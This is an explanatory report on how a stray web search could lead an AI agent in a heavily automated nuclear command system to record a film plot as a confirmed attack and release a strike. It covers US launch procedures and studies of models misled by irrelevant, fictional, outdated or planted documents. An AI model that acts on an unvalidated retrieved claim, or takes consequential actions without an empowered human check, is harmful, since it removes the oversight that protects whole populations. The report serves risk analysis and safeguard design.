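# How a misfired web search could trigger an AI-run nuclear launch system

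## The scenario and how nuclear launch works today

Nuclear command and control is the system of people, rules, sensors, computers and communications that a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and send or withhold the order. The US military has automated parts of this system since the 1950s, mainly the radars and computers that detect bombers and missiles, but people still decide whether to launch. Language models that can search the web and operate other software could make a new kind of accident possible, in which a trivial search error leads to a launch. This report uses an invented example, the Chicago query, to show the steps such an accident would require.

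An operator in a heavily automated command centre wants to know how long the characters in a film have before a missile lands. She types "Chicago missile impact time" and presses enter before adding the title. The box she has typed into belongs to the command system's AI agent, a model that can take actions through software tools as well as produce text. The agent passes her words to a web search, which returns a plot summary written, as usual, in the present tense: a missile is heading for Chicago and will hit within minutes. The snippet doesn't mention a film, and the software records "attack on the homeland: confirmed". That entry releases a retaliatory strike under a standing rule meant for a very different kind of confirmation.

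The film could be a real one, such as Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite* (2025), which follows American officials through the minutes in which a single missile of unknown origin flies towards Chicago. A search on those four words could turn up its plot. The operator's question is a stray query, which is a search that no one meant to make, or one whose result is used for a purpose the searcher never intended.

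This scenario is a thought experiment, and there is no public evidence that any state runs such a system. Governments have found it fairly easy to disavow the idea of an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), though they have not formally committed to renouncing one.

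For the story to end in a launch, five things have to go wrong together:

1. The search returns a wrong result, here a piece of fiction.
2. The software takes that result as live fact.
3. The machine is able to act on what it has recorded, because someone has connected it to the weapons.
4. No person effectively checks it. Somebody may be in the room, but nobody whose approval the system needs and who is in a position to refuse.
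5. Nobody clearly holds the authority to order the launch or to stop it.

The bad search and the misreading take seconds, but the connection to the weapons, the missing check and the unclear authority result from decisions people make months or years earlier, in design reviews and regulations. One working safeguard at any step would prevent the launch, leaving only a record of the error in a log.

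### How a US launch order reaches the crews

Outsiders know the American system best, and it is very different from the one in the scenario. Hays (2026) describes it in *On the Precipice* using a hypothetical Russian first strike. The first warning would probably come from infrared satellites, which detect the heat of rising missiles. Ground radars then search for the same missiles. The system requires confirmation from independent sources so that a fault in one sensor is not mistaken for an attack. Specialists call this principle dual phenomenology.

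If the warning signs are serious enough, officers at the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon start a series of scripted conferences over secure lines. The participants are the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters responsible for the nuclear forces. They assess the warning data in the early conferences, move to a missile attack conference if the evidence grows stronger, and use a last conference to oversee the sending of any order. Only the president can order nuclear use, as the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* explains, so the system is designed to inform the president and then transmit the president's decision.

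The Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for the US Congress, describes what happens next. A military aide who is always near the president carries a case, the "football", which reportedly contains a book of prepared war plans. The president picks one, or asks STRATCOM for an alternative if there is time. Before giving the order, he must identify himself to officers at the Pentagon using codes from a card known as the "biscuit", a step called authentication. According to Brookings (2020), the secretary of defense or another official would generally verify that the order came from the president, and STRATCOM then passes it to the crews on land and at sea, who verify it themselves.

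The order travels as an emergency action message, a short encrypted code sent over several channels at once, including satellite links, radio, and aircraft that trail long antennas to reach submerged submarines. The crews compare the message with sealed codes they already hold. Under the two-person rule, two authorised operators must each confirm the order and act on it. The military splits critical knowledge so that no one person knows enough to complete the arming or launch procedure alone. Most of the weapons also have electronic locks called permissive action links.

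These precautions protect well against a rogue officer or a forged message, but much less against a mistaken belief at the top. The biscuit proves who is speaking, and the sealed codes prove that the message is the one the command centre sent. Neither shows whether missiles are really on their way, so a genuine order based on a false warning would pass every check between the president and the launch crew. In the Chicago query, the error enters even earlier, at the stage where the American system uses satellites, radars and a conference of senior officers. Whether the codes further down would stop it depends on whether the software is designed to issue a valid message by itself.

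After that, very little time remains for second thoughts. The Congressional Research Service (2024) cites estimates by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading authority on command and control. Once the order reached the war room, staff would execute it in about a minute. Land-based Minuteman missiles would fire in two minutes and submarines in 15. Crews can recall bombers but not missiles. According to the opening statement at a November 2017 hearing of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, nobody can revoke the order once the president has given it and officials have verified it.

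### Launch on warning and the minutes it leaves

Launch on warning means firing back based on sensor data, before the incoming warheads land. The reasoning dates from the Cold War. A massive first strike might destroy a country's command system and the missiles in its silos, so a country that waited could lose the ability to retaliate. An enemy who knew this might be tempted to strike.

The Congressional Research Service puts the flight time of a long-range missile from Russia at around 30 minutes, and perhaps half that for one fired from a submarine near the US coast. Within that time, the US would have to detect the attack, assess it, hold the conferences, decide how to respond, transmit the order and launch. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to review the information and options and make a choice.

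He would not be obliged to use them that way. Submarines at sea would probably survive an attack, and bombers can take off early in a crisis, so a president can wait and still have forces to retaliate with. Hays distinguishes launching on confirmed warning, waiting for the first detonations, and riding out the entire strike before replying. US plans contain elements of all these, and Washington deliberately keeps quiet about which it would prefer. (The labels are slippery. Hays uses "launch under attack" for waiting until warheads have gone off, while the Congressional Research Service uses it for a prompt launch.)

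Whether the United States should keep the prompt option is still disputed. Critics point to the several false alarms the country had during the Cold War. A president who had acted on one within the 30-minute window would have started a nuclear war. Critics argue that removing the prompt option would force leaders to wait for better information. Defenders reply that presidents can already choose to wait, that having both options strengthens deterrence, and that under present conditions no president or adviser would be likely to interpret an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack.

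That last reply depends on someone who can look at a warning and find it implausible. The standing rule in the Chicago query removes that person. The rule is also needlessly hasty. The case for launching within minutes applies to a strike large enough to disarm the victim, but the plot summary describes a single missile, which cannot destroy the American arsenal. A president who believed the summary would still have time to call Moscow and Beijing and check whether Chicago had been hit.

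### What a language model with search is

A language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict, piece by piece, how a text continues. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Without outside sources, the model can draw only on its training data, which ends at some date, and it sometimes produces fluent but false statements.

Retrieval is the usual remedy. The software turns the question into a search query and sends it to a search engine or a database. The search engine ranks pages by how well they seem to match the query. The software then copies passages from the top results into the model's input, next to the original question, and the model writes its answer from the combined text. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or say they have "grounded" the model in its sources.

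In the Chicago query, the fetched passage reaches the model as more text. Details of where it came from, when it was written and what kind of document it is are included only if the software adds them or the passage mentions them. Without the page title and web address, a film synopsis can look much like a news bulletin. If the model is an agent, its output can also be a command to another program instead of a sentence for a person to read. The same process that would have given the operator a wrong answer about Chicago can then change an entry in a database that other software acts on, if the agent is connected to that database.

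### Where AI had reached by late 2026

Published accounts of AI in nuclear command seem at first to contradict each other. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had run the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear communications systems or its formal decision procedures. A few months earlier, participants in a workshop of 30 specialists had agreed that AI was already in parts of the US system, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025).

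Much of the gap comes from differences in definition. The workshop was counting "classic AI", programs that follow human-written rules, such as those that merge data from several command centres for early warning. Participants thought the United States was probably exploring machine learning too, but could not tell whether it was considering generative models, the family that includes chatbots. The answer also depends on which part of the nuclear enterprise a writer means. By Shanahan's count, the Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command, control and communications systems, and far more ordinary military systems feed into them or could.

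Warning has been automated the longest. Computers were processing air-defence radar data in the 1950s, and by the 1970s satellites were using automated recognition of infrared signatures to detect missile plumes against the background. Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that today's early-warning systems are semi-automated and still rely on human operators to interpret incoming data. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile, to reduce false tracks. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms for distinguishing trajectories in clutter, and in 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology to connect satellite, radar and other intelligence data. The programs that sort missiles from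 clutter use physical measurements, which a film synopsis does not supply. A system that also uses "other intelligence" is a little more exposed, depending on what that phrase covers.

AI has moved fastest into intelligence work, which is also where something like the Chicago query is easiest to picture. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams lists intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support among the uses already entering the nuclear enterprise. Williams argues that these can shape how leaders interpret a warning even if no AI is involved in the launch order.

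A US operation during the 2026 war with Iran, which involved no American nuclear weapons, gives that argument some weight. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, recounts a CNN report that US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an analyst working with AI had misidentified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military aircraft were in the air before anyone discovered the mistake. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), and its report doesn't explain how the analyst used the AI, so outsiders can't tell whether a search result, a misreading or carelessness caused the error. US forces still acted on a false claim produced with software's help, but only after people believed it, and people stopped the operation.

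The nuclear side of the Pentagon is behind the rest of the department in using AI for planning. Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" while the department concentrates on operational planning, intelligence analysis and office functions. They also mention work on AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear communications. Hays describes tools that might one day model an adversary's reactions or point out options in a crisis, something like a war game running in near real time. The 2025 workshop rated planning, targeting and decision support among the higher-risk uses of AI, well above maintenance, and its participants knew of no agreed US guidance or metrics for judging such proposals. They also noted that much of the American system is too old to support modern AI in operations, which gives some protection, though modernisation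 will reduce it.

Public evidence indicates that AI is not involved in the launch order itself. General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told senators in March 2025 that the United States would keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Taken literally, "informing" extends that promise to the work of analysts, where it is much harder to keep than at the launch stage. The Chinese and American presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement is not binding on either country. The evidence is better for the United States, where commanders testify in public and outside specialists can compare information, than for Russia, China or North Korea.

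In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, delivered in Washington a year after his article, Shanahan (2026) said that the gravest risks may come less from giving AI authority over the weapons than from how it changes the information commanders believe, how quickly they have to act, and what software does on their behalf.

### GenAI.mil, a search-connected model for the office

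The US military uses language models with web search. On 9 December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial AI models. The first model on the site was Google's Gemini for Government. The War Department (2025), as the Department of Defense now also calls itself, said the model offers retrieval-augmented generation and is "web-grounded against Google Search". It said these features were meant to make the output reliable and reduce hallucinations, which are things a model makes up.

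The software used at the start of the Chicago query is therefore ordinary military office software. The announcement's reasoning also has a gap, because grounding helps when a model would otherwise invent an answer, but not when the software accurately retrieves a passage that the model then misunderstands. The Chicago plot summary is such a passage, since everything in it is true of the film.

GenAI.mil is an office tool, and nothing in the announcement connects it with nuclear command. The department cleared it for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified. Google Cloud (2025) describes the product as support for unclassified business processes, available to three million civilian and military staff. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memo to the workforce gave writing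 documents and conducting research as examples of its use. The Pentagon has since added versions of ChatGPT and Grok. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* (Lopez) quotes the department's description of the ChatGPT version as a tool for "document-heavy unclassified work" such as policy, planning, logistics and administration.

The publicity for the website's launch is still easy to misread. It promises AI for every "warfighter", mentions agentic workflows, and says the tools will be on desktops at American military installations around the world. Staff at bases that house nuclear forces presumably have the website too. An answer from it would reach a nuclear decision through people. Someone would look a thing up and paste the answer into a summary, and a colleague would use the summary in an assessment. In a 2025 article, Shanahan asks national security leaders to require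 disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options, because material that staff produced for another purpose can end up in nuclear planning without a label. Several of the people handling the answer would probably recognise the plot of a film. The mistake about the ship's cargo was less obvious, and it led to aircraft taking off.

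## How a search returns the wrong thing and a model believes it

The search at the start of the Chicago query works as its engineers intended, since a question about a film returns a page about that film. Retrieval has five steps: writing the query, matching pages, ranking them, cutting excerpts and reading them. Any of these steps can still go wrong while all the equipment is working properly.

### Writing the query

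In the simplest version of the accident, the agent passes the operator's words to the search engine unchanged. Many agents instead write their own queries from their context, which is all the text in front of them, including the user's message, the developer's standing instructions, the earlier conversation and the results of previous searches. In a command centre, the standing instructions might include watching for threats to the homeland. The agent could then easily turn a half-finished question about a film into a news search for "missile attack Chicago latest". The operator may never see the new wording.

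Few measurements of this kind of leakage exist. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) provides the closest evidence, on models that search when searching cannot help. The problem was worst in models trained to reason at length, when results were noisy, and in long conversations, where unnecessary searches tended to compound from one turn to the next.

Ambiguous names cause trouble even when the query is clean. "Chicago" can mean the city, the musical, the rock band or a thriller's fictional version of the city. A colleague who had heard the operator talking about the film would know which one she meant, but the search engine receives only the four words in her query.

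### Matching and ranking

Older search engines match words. A standard formula, BM25, scores a page by how often the query's words occur in it and gives rare words more weight, so "missile" counts for more than "time". Many newer systems compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for the meaning of a text. A separate model produces the lists and is trained to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) indexed Wikipedia with lists of 768 numbers each.

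The usual way to compare two lists is cosine similarity. The engine multiplies the lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of both lists:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

As a simplified example, suppose an embedding has three numbers, which measure how much a text concerns Chicago, missiles and the weather (the individual numbers in real embeddings have no such clear meanings). The operator's query is (0.8, 0.6, 0), the film plot is (0.7, 0.7, 0.1), and a Chicago weather forecast is (0.9, 0.1, 0.4).

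- For the film plot, the products add up to 0.56 + 0.42 + 0 = 0.98. The query has length 1 and the plot has length 0.995, so the similarity is 0.98 / 0.995 = 0.985.
- For the weather page, the products add up to 0.72 + 0.06 + 0 = 0.78. The page has length 0.990, so the similarity is 0.78 / 0.990 = 0.79.

The film plot ranks first by a wide margin. The calculation does not depend on whether the missile exists. A bulletin about a real missile would get almost the same numbers as the plot, because the two texts mean almost the same thing. Web search engines also use other signals, such as a site's reputation and how recently the page was updated, but a popular encyclopedia's article on a new film does well on those too.

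Nearest-match search also returns a result even when every match is poor. Without the film page, the weather forecast would rank first, with a score of 0.79. Engineers can prevent this by having the engine reject any result that scores below a cut-off, say 0.9. That would exclude the weather forecast, but the film plot would still pass almost any cut-off low enough to keep the engine usable.

Many systems then apply a reranker, a slower model that reads the query together with each of the top passages and sorts them again. Reranking generally brings better passages to the top, but any irrelevant passages still there look a lot like answers, because they have been selected twice. Amiraz and colleagues found that the higher an irrelevant passage ranked, the more likely it was to mislead the model that read it, and that reranking made the irrelevant passages at the very top even more misleading.

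### Cutting the excerpt

The model seldom reads whole pages. In *LiveNewsBench* (2026), a test built on recent news, every model tested searched more often than it opened a full page, which suggests that models take what they can from the snippets in the search results. A snippet might include the sentence about the missile but leave out the title, the date and the heading "Plot".

Longer excerpts don't necessarily solve this. In one common test set-up, the software returns 512 tokens (word fragments) from each page, or somewhat under 400 words. A plot summary can run for longer than that without mentioning that it describes a film. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that in some settings, answers got worse when more text was retrieved, even though the model received the right passage more often. It distinguishes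 between failing to find the right passage, failing to fit it into the model's input, and failing to use it once it is there.

Retrieval accuracy can depend heavily on a word or two of labelling. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes a test in which old facts originally carried a textual marker of their age. When the researchers removed such a marker, the accuracy of ordinary retrieval systems fell by as much as 14 percentage points, because those systems had no other way to tell old facts from new ones. The word "film" serves as a similar marker in the Chicago query, which is why labels recording a passage's origin are among the possible safeguards.

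### Four kinds of error

People often call any wrong answer from a chatbot a hallucination, but the causes differ, and so do the remedies.

| Error | What goes wrong | Example in the command centre |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant result | The passage has no bearing on the question | The Chicago weather forecast |
| Relevant but false result | The passage addresses the question and is wrong | A hoax post about a missile over Chicago |
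| True but outdated result | The passage was right when someone wrote it | A bulletin about an alert that ended last year |
| Invention | No source supports the statement | The model adds "nine minutes to impact" when no page gives a figure |

Better ranking would remove the weather forecast from the results. Comparing several sources might expose the hoax, and a reliable date would help show that the bulletin was old. Checking the answer against the retrieved pages would catch the invented figure of nine minutes.

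The film plot is harder to place. It is a correct answer to the operator's question. As an answer to "Is the country under attack?" it is irrelevant, since it contains no information about the present, yet it has the form of a complete and specific reply. A model that takes it for news will treat it much as it would treat a false report. Checking the answer against the source would not expose the mistake, since the summary is accurate. (Anyone who can publish a web page can also plant false text for models to find, which adds to the supply of bad results.)

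### How irrelevant text changes an answer

Models are easily distracted by irrelevant text. In 2023, Shi and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to school mathematics problems, and the models' accuracy fell.

*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions as simple as the capital of Germany. The researchers measured the raw score that a model gives to "Berlin" as the next word. Putting "Computers are useful" before the question lowered that score by 1.1, even though the sentence names no other capital. A sentence that stated the right answer raised it by 4.8. The researchers traced part of the loss to a small number of attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words the model draws on. These heads gave some of their attention to the stray sentence, and their support for the right answer weakened. Blocking about ten heads, roughly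 1% of the total, from reading the added text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average. The models were small, and some were several years old, so the numbers may not carry over to current systems.

Amiraz and colleagues gave a model a question and a passage without the answer, and told it to decline if the answer was missing. They called the probability that it would answer anyway the passage's distracting effect, and counted passages above 0.8 as hard distractions. When they placed a hard distraction next to a passage that did contain the answer, accuracy fell by 6 to 11 percentage points across seven open models. In the largest, which had 70 billion parameters, it fell from 81.1% to 75.2%. The same passages tended to mislead all the models, so asking a second model may add less protection than one would hope.

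In one example, the question was which film features the song "On the Road Again", and the correct answer was *Honeysuckle Rose*. A distracting passage explained that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. A small model given both this passage and one with the correct answer replied *Smokey and the Bandit II*, repeating the claim even though the passage said it was mistaken. The passage hardly affected the 70-billion-parameter model, for which its distracting effect was about 0.04.

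The operator's mistake is probably closest to accepting a true answer to a similar question. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) tested search agents by adding factual material about a question similar to the one they had to answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points across 12 combinations of model and test. On one test, Tongyi Deep Research dropped from 69.3% to 52.0%, while Gemini 3 Flash lost only 3.3 points. The added snippets appeared in both agents' search results, but Tongyi opened at least one added document in 74 of 100 runs and Gemini did so in two. Some agents are already fairly good at ignoring the wrong page, but their overall accuracy did not predict which ones.

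### Fiction and satire

Soon after Google added AI summaries to its search results in 2024, the summaries included advice to put glue on pizza and eat rocks. The advice apparently came from joking Reddit posts and articles in the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) recounts these cases and describes an experiment on the same weakness.

Researchers invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, so that no model could already know the answers, and had a model write documents about them in different styles. One style was fan fiction, amateur stories that often borrow from popular films and books. In a typical document, a character remembers reading that an agency has a budget of $9.5 billion. Each tested model received one such document with its web address, 15 irrelevant documents, and a factual question, such as how large the agency's budget is.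 The researchers told it to ignore any source that was not clearly trustworthy and to say "I don't know" if it lacked reliable information.

Most models answered from the story anyway. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 both did so in 99.8% of cases. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, at 71.3%. When asked directly, the models could identify which kinds of source were more reliable, but they didn't apply that distinction when answering. In one summary-writing task, Gemini's reasoning included the point that fan fiction is creative writing and not a factual source, but its summary still included a grant programme that existed only in the story.

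The models made far fewer errors when they also had a reliable document that contradicted the story. With an encyclopedia entry beside the fan fiction, o3's error rate was 2.8% and GPT-4o's was 24.3%. They could often choose well between two sources but were bad at rejecting a lone source and leaving the question unanswered.

The test probably exaggerates the danger to the operator, because a model has no reason to doubt an imaginary agency's budget, whereas a missile heading for Chicago is an extraordinary claim. The models tested are also old by now, and some newer ones do take genre into account. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, asked four models to judge whether news stories were credible. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected true entertainment stories more often than other true stories, by 8.8 and 10.1 percentage points, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini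 3 Flash showed no comparable difference. A bias against entertainment pages would help with the Chicago query, provided the excerpt still looked like entertainment.

### Knowing when to decline

A careful assistant would tell the operator that it has found a description of a missile but cannot tell whether the events are real. Retrieval seems to make such an answer less likely.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared models with and without retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without the text and 52% with it. The figure fell from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only slightly for GPT-4o, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this fall is expected, since the text often supplied the answer. But the models also gave wrong answers in many cases where the text was not enough to settle the question. The researchers suspect that having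 any text at all makes a model more confident.

To separate the two cases, they called context sufficient if it allows a plausible answer to the question. If someone asks which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is a Paris in France and another in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. A model acting as judge applied this definition with 93% accuracy on 115 difficult examples. When the system combined the judge's rating with the answering model's confidence, and declined to answer if the combined score was low, the share of given answers that were correct rose by 2 to 10%.

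This kind of check might not stop the Chicago query. The definition deliberately counts context as sufficient even if the answer it contains is wrong, because a system in use doesn't know the right answer in advance. A plot summary that gives the missile's flight time is therefore sufficient context for a question about the time of impact. The judge would have to recognize that "Chicago" might mean the city in a story, as "Paris" might mean the town in Texas, and the excerpt may not suggest that.

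*Over-Searching* found that search made models more accurate on questions that had answers but worse at declining questions that had none. Models declined much more readily when the results included negative evidence, meaning text that suggested there was no answer. Such text hardly exists for a missile attack, because newspapers don't routinely report that no missiles are approaching Chicago. The film plot might therefore be the only page that addresses the question. In a similar situation, o3 repeated fan fiction 99.8% of the time.

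### Old pages and what the model already knows

When retrieved text contradicts the answer a model would otherwise give, the model has to settle on one of them. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested this in *Stale-Document Poisoning* with 317 changes to official advice or rules in medicine, law, software and online platform policy. They used only questions the model answered correctly on its own, then gave it one genuine but outdated document.

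GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in 2026, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers. It did much better in other fields, switching in 12 of 46 legal cases, 2 of 18 software cases and 2 of 15 platform policy cases, though these samples are small. It is not clear why the model did so much worse in medicine.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference. When the researchers showed two smaller models an outdated medical document, the models changed 30% and 37% of their correct answers. When the researchers told them to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Developers who want a system to stick to its sources may well write such an instruction. It also has benefits, because the models almost always corrected themselves when the document was up to date.

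Two large open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, rarely worked out from dates alone that advice had expired. In 50 further cases, the researchers kept the document the same and changed only the date on which the model had to answer, so that the advice was valid on one date and out of date on the other. Qwen changed its answer as required in 6 cases and Llama in 7. When the text stated when the advice stopped applying, both changed their answers in nearly every case.

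Plot summaries don't go out of date, and the dates on their pages can be misleading. A volunteer who corrects a spelling mistake in the film's article may give the whole page a new date. Ahmed and colleagues also tried ranking documents partly by how recent they were. This cut the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were right, but when the dates were wrong, the system never chose the current document.

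### Audits of AI search

Laboratory tests often use difficult questions or altered documents, so they are a poor guide to how often ordinary products go wrong. Audits by news organisations are a better guide. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with 22 media organisations in 18 countries and 14 languages. Journalists assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news.

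*Study: AI assistants misrepresent news content 45% of the time*, published by The Sofia Globe, reports that 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news had at least one significant problem. That figure includes missing or misleading attributions, which affected 31% of answers, so it is not a rate of false statements. Major accuracy problems, such as invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. Gemini performed worst overall, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing.

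ASIS International, an association of security professionals, noted in its summary of the audit that some answers presented satire or opinion as fact. It also reported that the share of answers to questions about BBC news with significant problems fell from 51% in a February 2025 BBC study to 37% in the audit.

Bad citations would make an error in the Chicago query's results harder to trace. An officer who wanted to know where "attack on the homeland" came from would need the link to the film page. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines and found all of them bad at citing news.

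The 2026 findings are better but mixed. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive political questions. But the chatbots sometimes presented old information as current, and some contradicted their own earlier answers. In a separate analysis of false claims and fake images circulating online, Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated misinformation even after the charity had published articles correcting it.

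### What repeated searching fixes

Engineers could reasonably object that much of this evidence concerns a model that reads one batch of text and answers. Current agents can search many times, open the pages they find, compare them and decline to answer if still unsure. There is evidence that this helps. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test in which the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claim.

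A claim already well known as propaganda is a fairly easy case, because plenty of pages contradict it. *DRNOISE* (2026) set a harder task. Each of its 100 questions had one right answer, which an agent could work out by combining ordinary records in two different ways. In one question, the agent had to find the supplier that held a current safety certificate and had delivered all its March shipments on time. No single record stated the answer. The researchers then added one plausible document that named the wrong supplier outright. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) similarly placed a false article at the top of the search results in an artificial internet. Both tests left all the truthful sources available.

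| Who answered | Test | Correct without the false document | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | *DRNOISE* | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | *DRNOISE* | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | *DRNOISE* | 81.7% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5 | *The Synthetic Web* | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| Humans | *The Synthetic Web* | 98% | 93% |

The human results served mainly to show that the questions were solvable, so they are not a careful comparison of people with machines. Even so, adding one page made the models' scores fall very sharply.

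These agents tended to stop searching early, though they could have continued. In *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 ran an average of 7.1 searches per question without the false document and 4.5 with it. In every run with the false document, it also retrieved at least one truthful record. GPT-5.4 often adopted the false answer even when the source had little apparent authority. Among questions it had previously answered correctly, it adopted the false answer on 84% when the claim came from a trade publication, 83% when it came from an official audit report, and 54% when it came from a hedged, anonymous forum post.

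Better instructions recovered much of the loss. In one series of runs, GPT-5.4 scored 12 out of 100 with the false document present. A general instruction to verify the evidence raised the score to 28, and instructions to check summaries against the underlying records raised it to 67. When the researchers skipped the search and gave the model all the records along with the false document, it got 91 right. GPT-5.4 could evidently do the reasoning, and most of its errors came from how it searched and when it stopped.

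The Chicago query is in some ways an easier problem than these. The truth about the supplier was spread across several records, but almost any other page about the missile would name the film, its director or its cast. An agent that opened the full article or searched again would very probably discover the mistake, and developers have released stronger models since these tests. No published experiment has tried this exact case, so the probability is a guess. The error is most likely when an agent reads only the search snippet, either because the snippet seems to answer the question or because the agent has a time limit. Designers of a warning system would have strong reasons to set one. The system would also run many searches. If an agent ran 5,000 a day and got 1% of them wrong, it would produce 50 wrong answers a day, most of them about unimportant matters.

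## Why a retrieved statement is not a warning of attack

The Chicago query ends with the database entry "attack on the homeland: confirmed", although nobody has confirmed anything. The software found a statement that a missile attack was happening and treated it as evidence of one. It then recorded that evidence as "confirmed", a term that missile-warning crews reserve for a validated warning, which is much harder to obtain.

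### Statements, evidence and warnings

The same sentence about a missile over Chicago could appear in a film synopsis, a hoax, a training script or a true news report, so its meaning alone doesn't establish that an attack is under way.

Evidence of an attack is anything that is more likely to appear if the attack is real than if it isn't. If the mayor of Chicago announced on live television that a missile had hit the city, that statement would be strong evidence, because mayors hardly ever make such announcements otherwise. The plot summary is not evidence, because it was online last week and will be online next week whether or not Chicago is attacked. To tell the two apart, a reader needs the provenance of each, which is the record of where it came from, when someone made it and what kind of thing it is.

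A warning is validated when trained people have checked the evidence by a fixed procedure and a responsible officer has accepted it. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes the American procedure as STRATCOM set it out in 2011. Crews first pick out a possible launch from a background of aurora, solar glare and known satellites. They then work out from its position and direction whether it threatens the United States or its allies, and send the result to the command centres. For North America, the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, validates the event and warns both governments. STRATCOM accepts that crews can reduce false reports but never eliminate them.

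Some of the smaller rules bear directly on the operator's slip. In peacetime, crews in the regional warning network must take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, before a missile report goes out. They begin practice voice reports with "exercise, exercise, exercise", and they must cancel a false report immediately. The operator in the Chicago query pressed enter once, and the text that came back had no label. (In a crisis, a site commander can drop the second press.)

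The standards also depend on who will use the warning. Regional commanders facing short-range missiles accept more false reports in exchange for speed, because troops lose very little if they take shelter unnecessarily. For an attack on the United States itself, STRATCOM's instruction allows "little room for error". A fast, error-prone search tool might be tolerable for regional warnings. But Hayes points out that both kinds of warning depend on the same satellites and ground stations, so a fault there could affect both.

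### Two kinds of sensor

Dual phenomenology is the American practice of confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor. It works because the sensors detect different physical effects. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) explained the practice to the Senate after a series of false alarms. Satellites compare the heat of a burning rocket motor with recordings of earlier Soviet launches, while ground radars track any solid object that reflects their radio waves.

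Few natural accidents can cause false alarms on infrared satellites and radar at the same time. Sunlight glinting off a cloud can look like a rocket plume to a satellite, but it produces no radar echo. In 1960 a new warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). An infrared satellite would not have reported an attack, because the moon has no rocket plume. The United States also has satellites that detect nuclear explosions, as War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* explains, and these could show whether a warhead had gone off.

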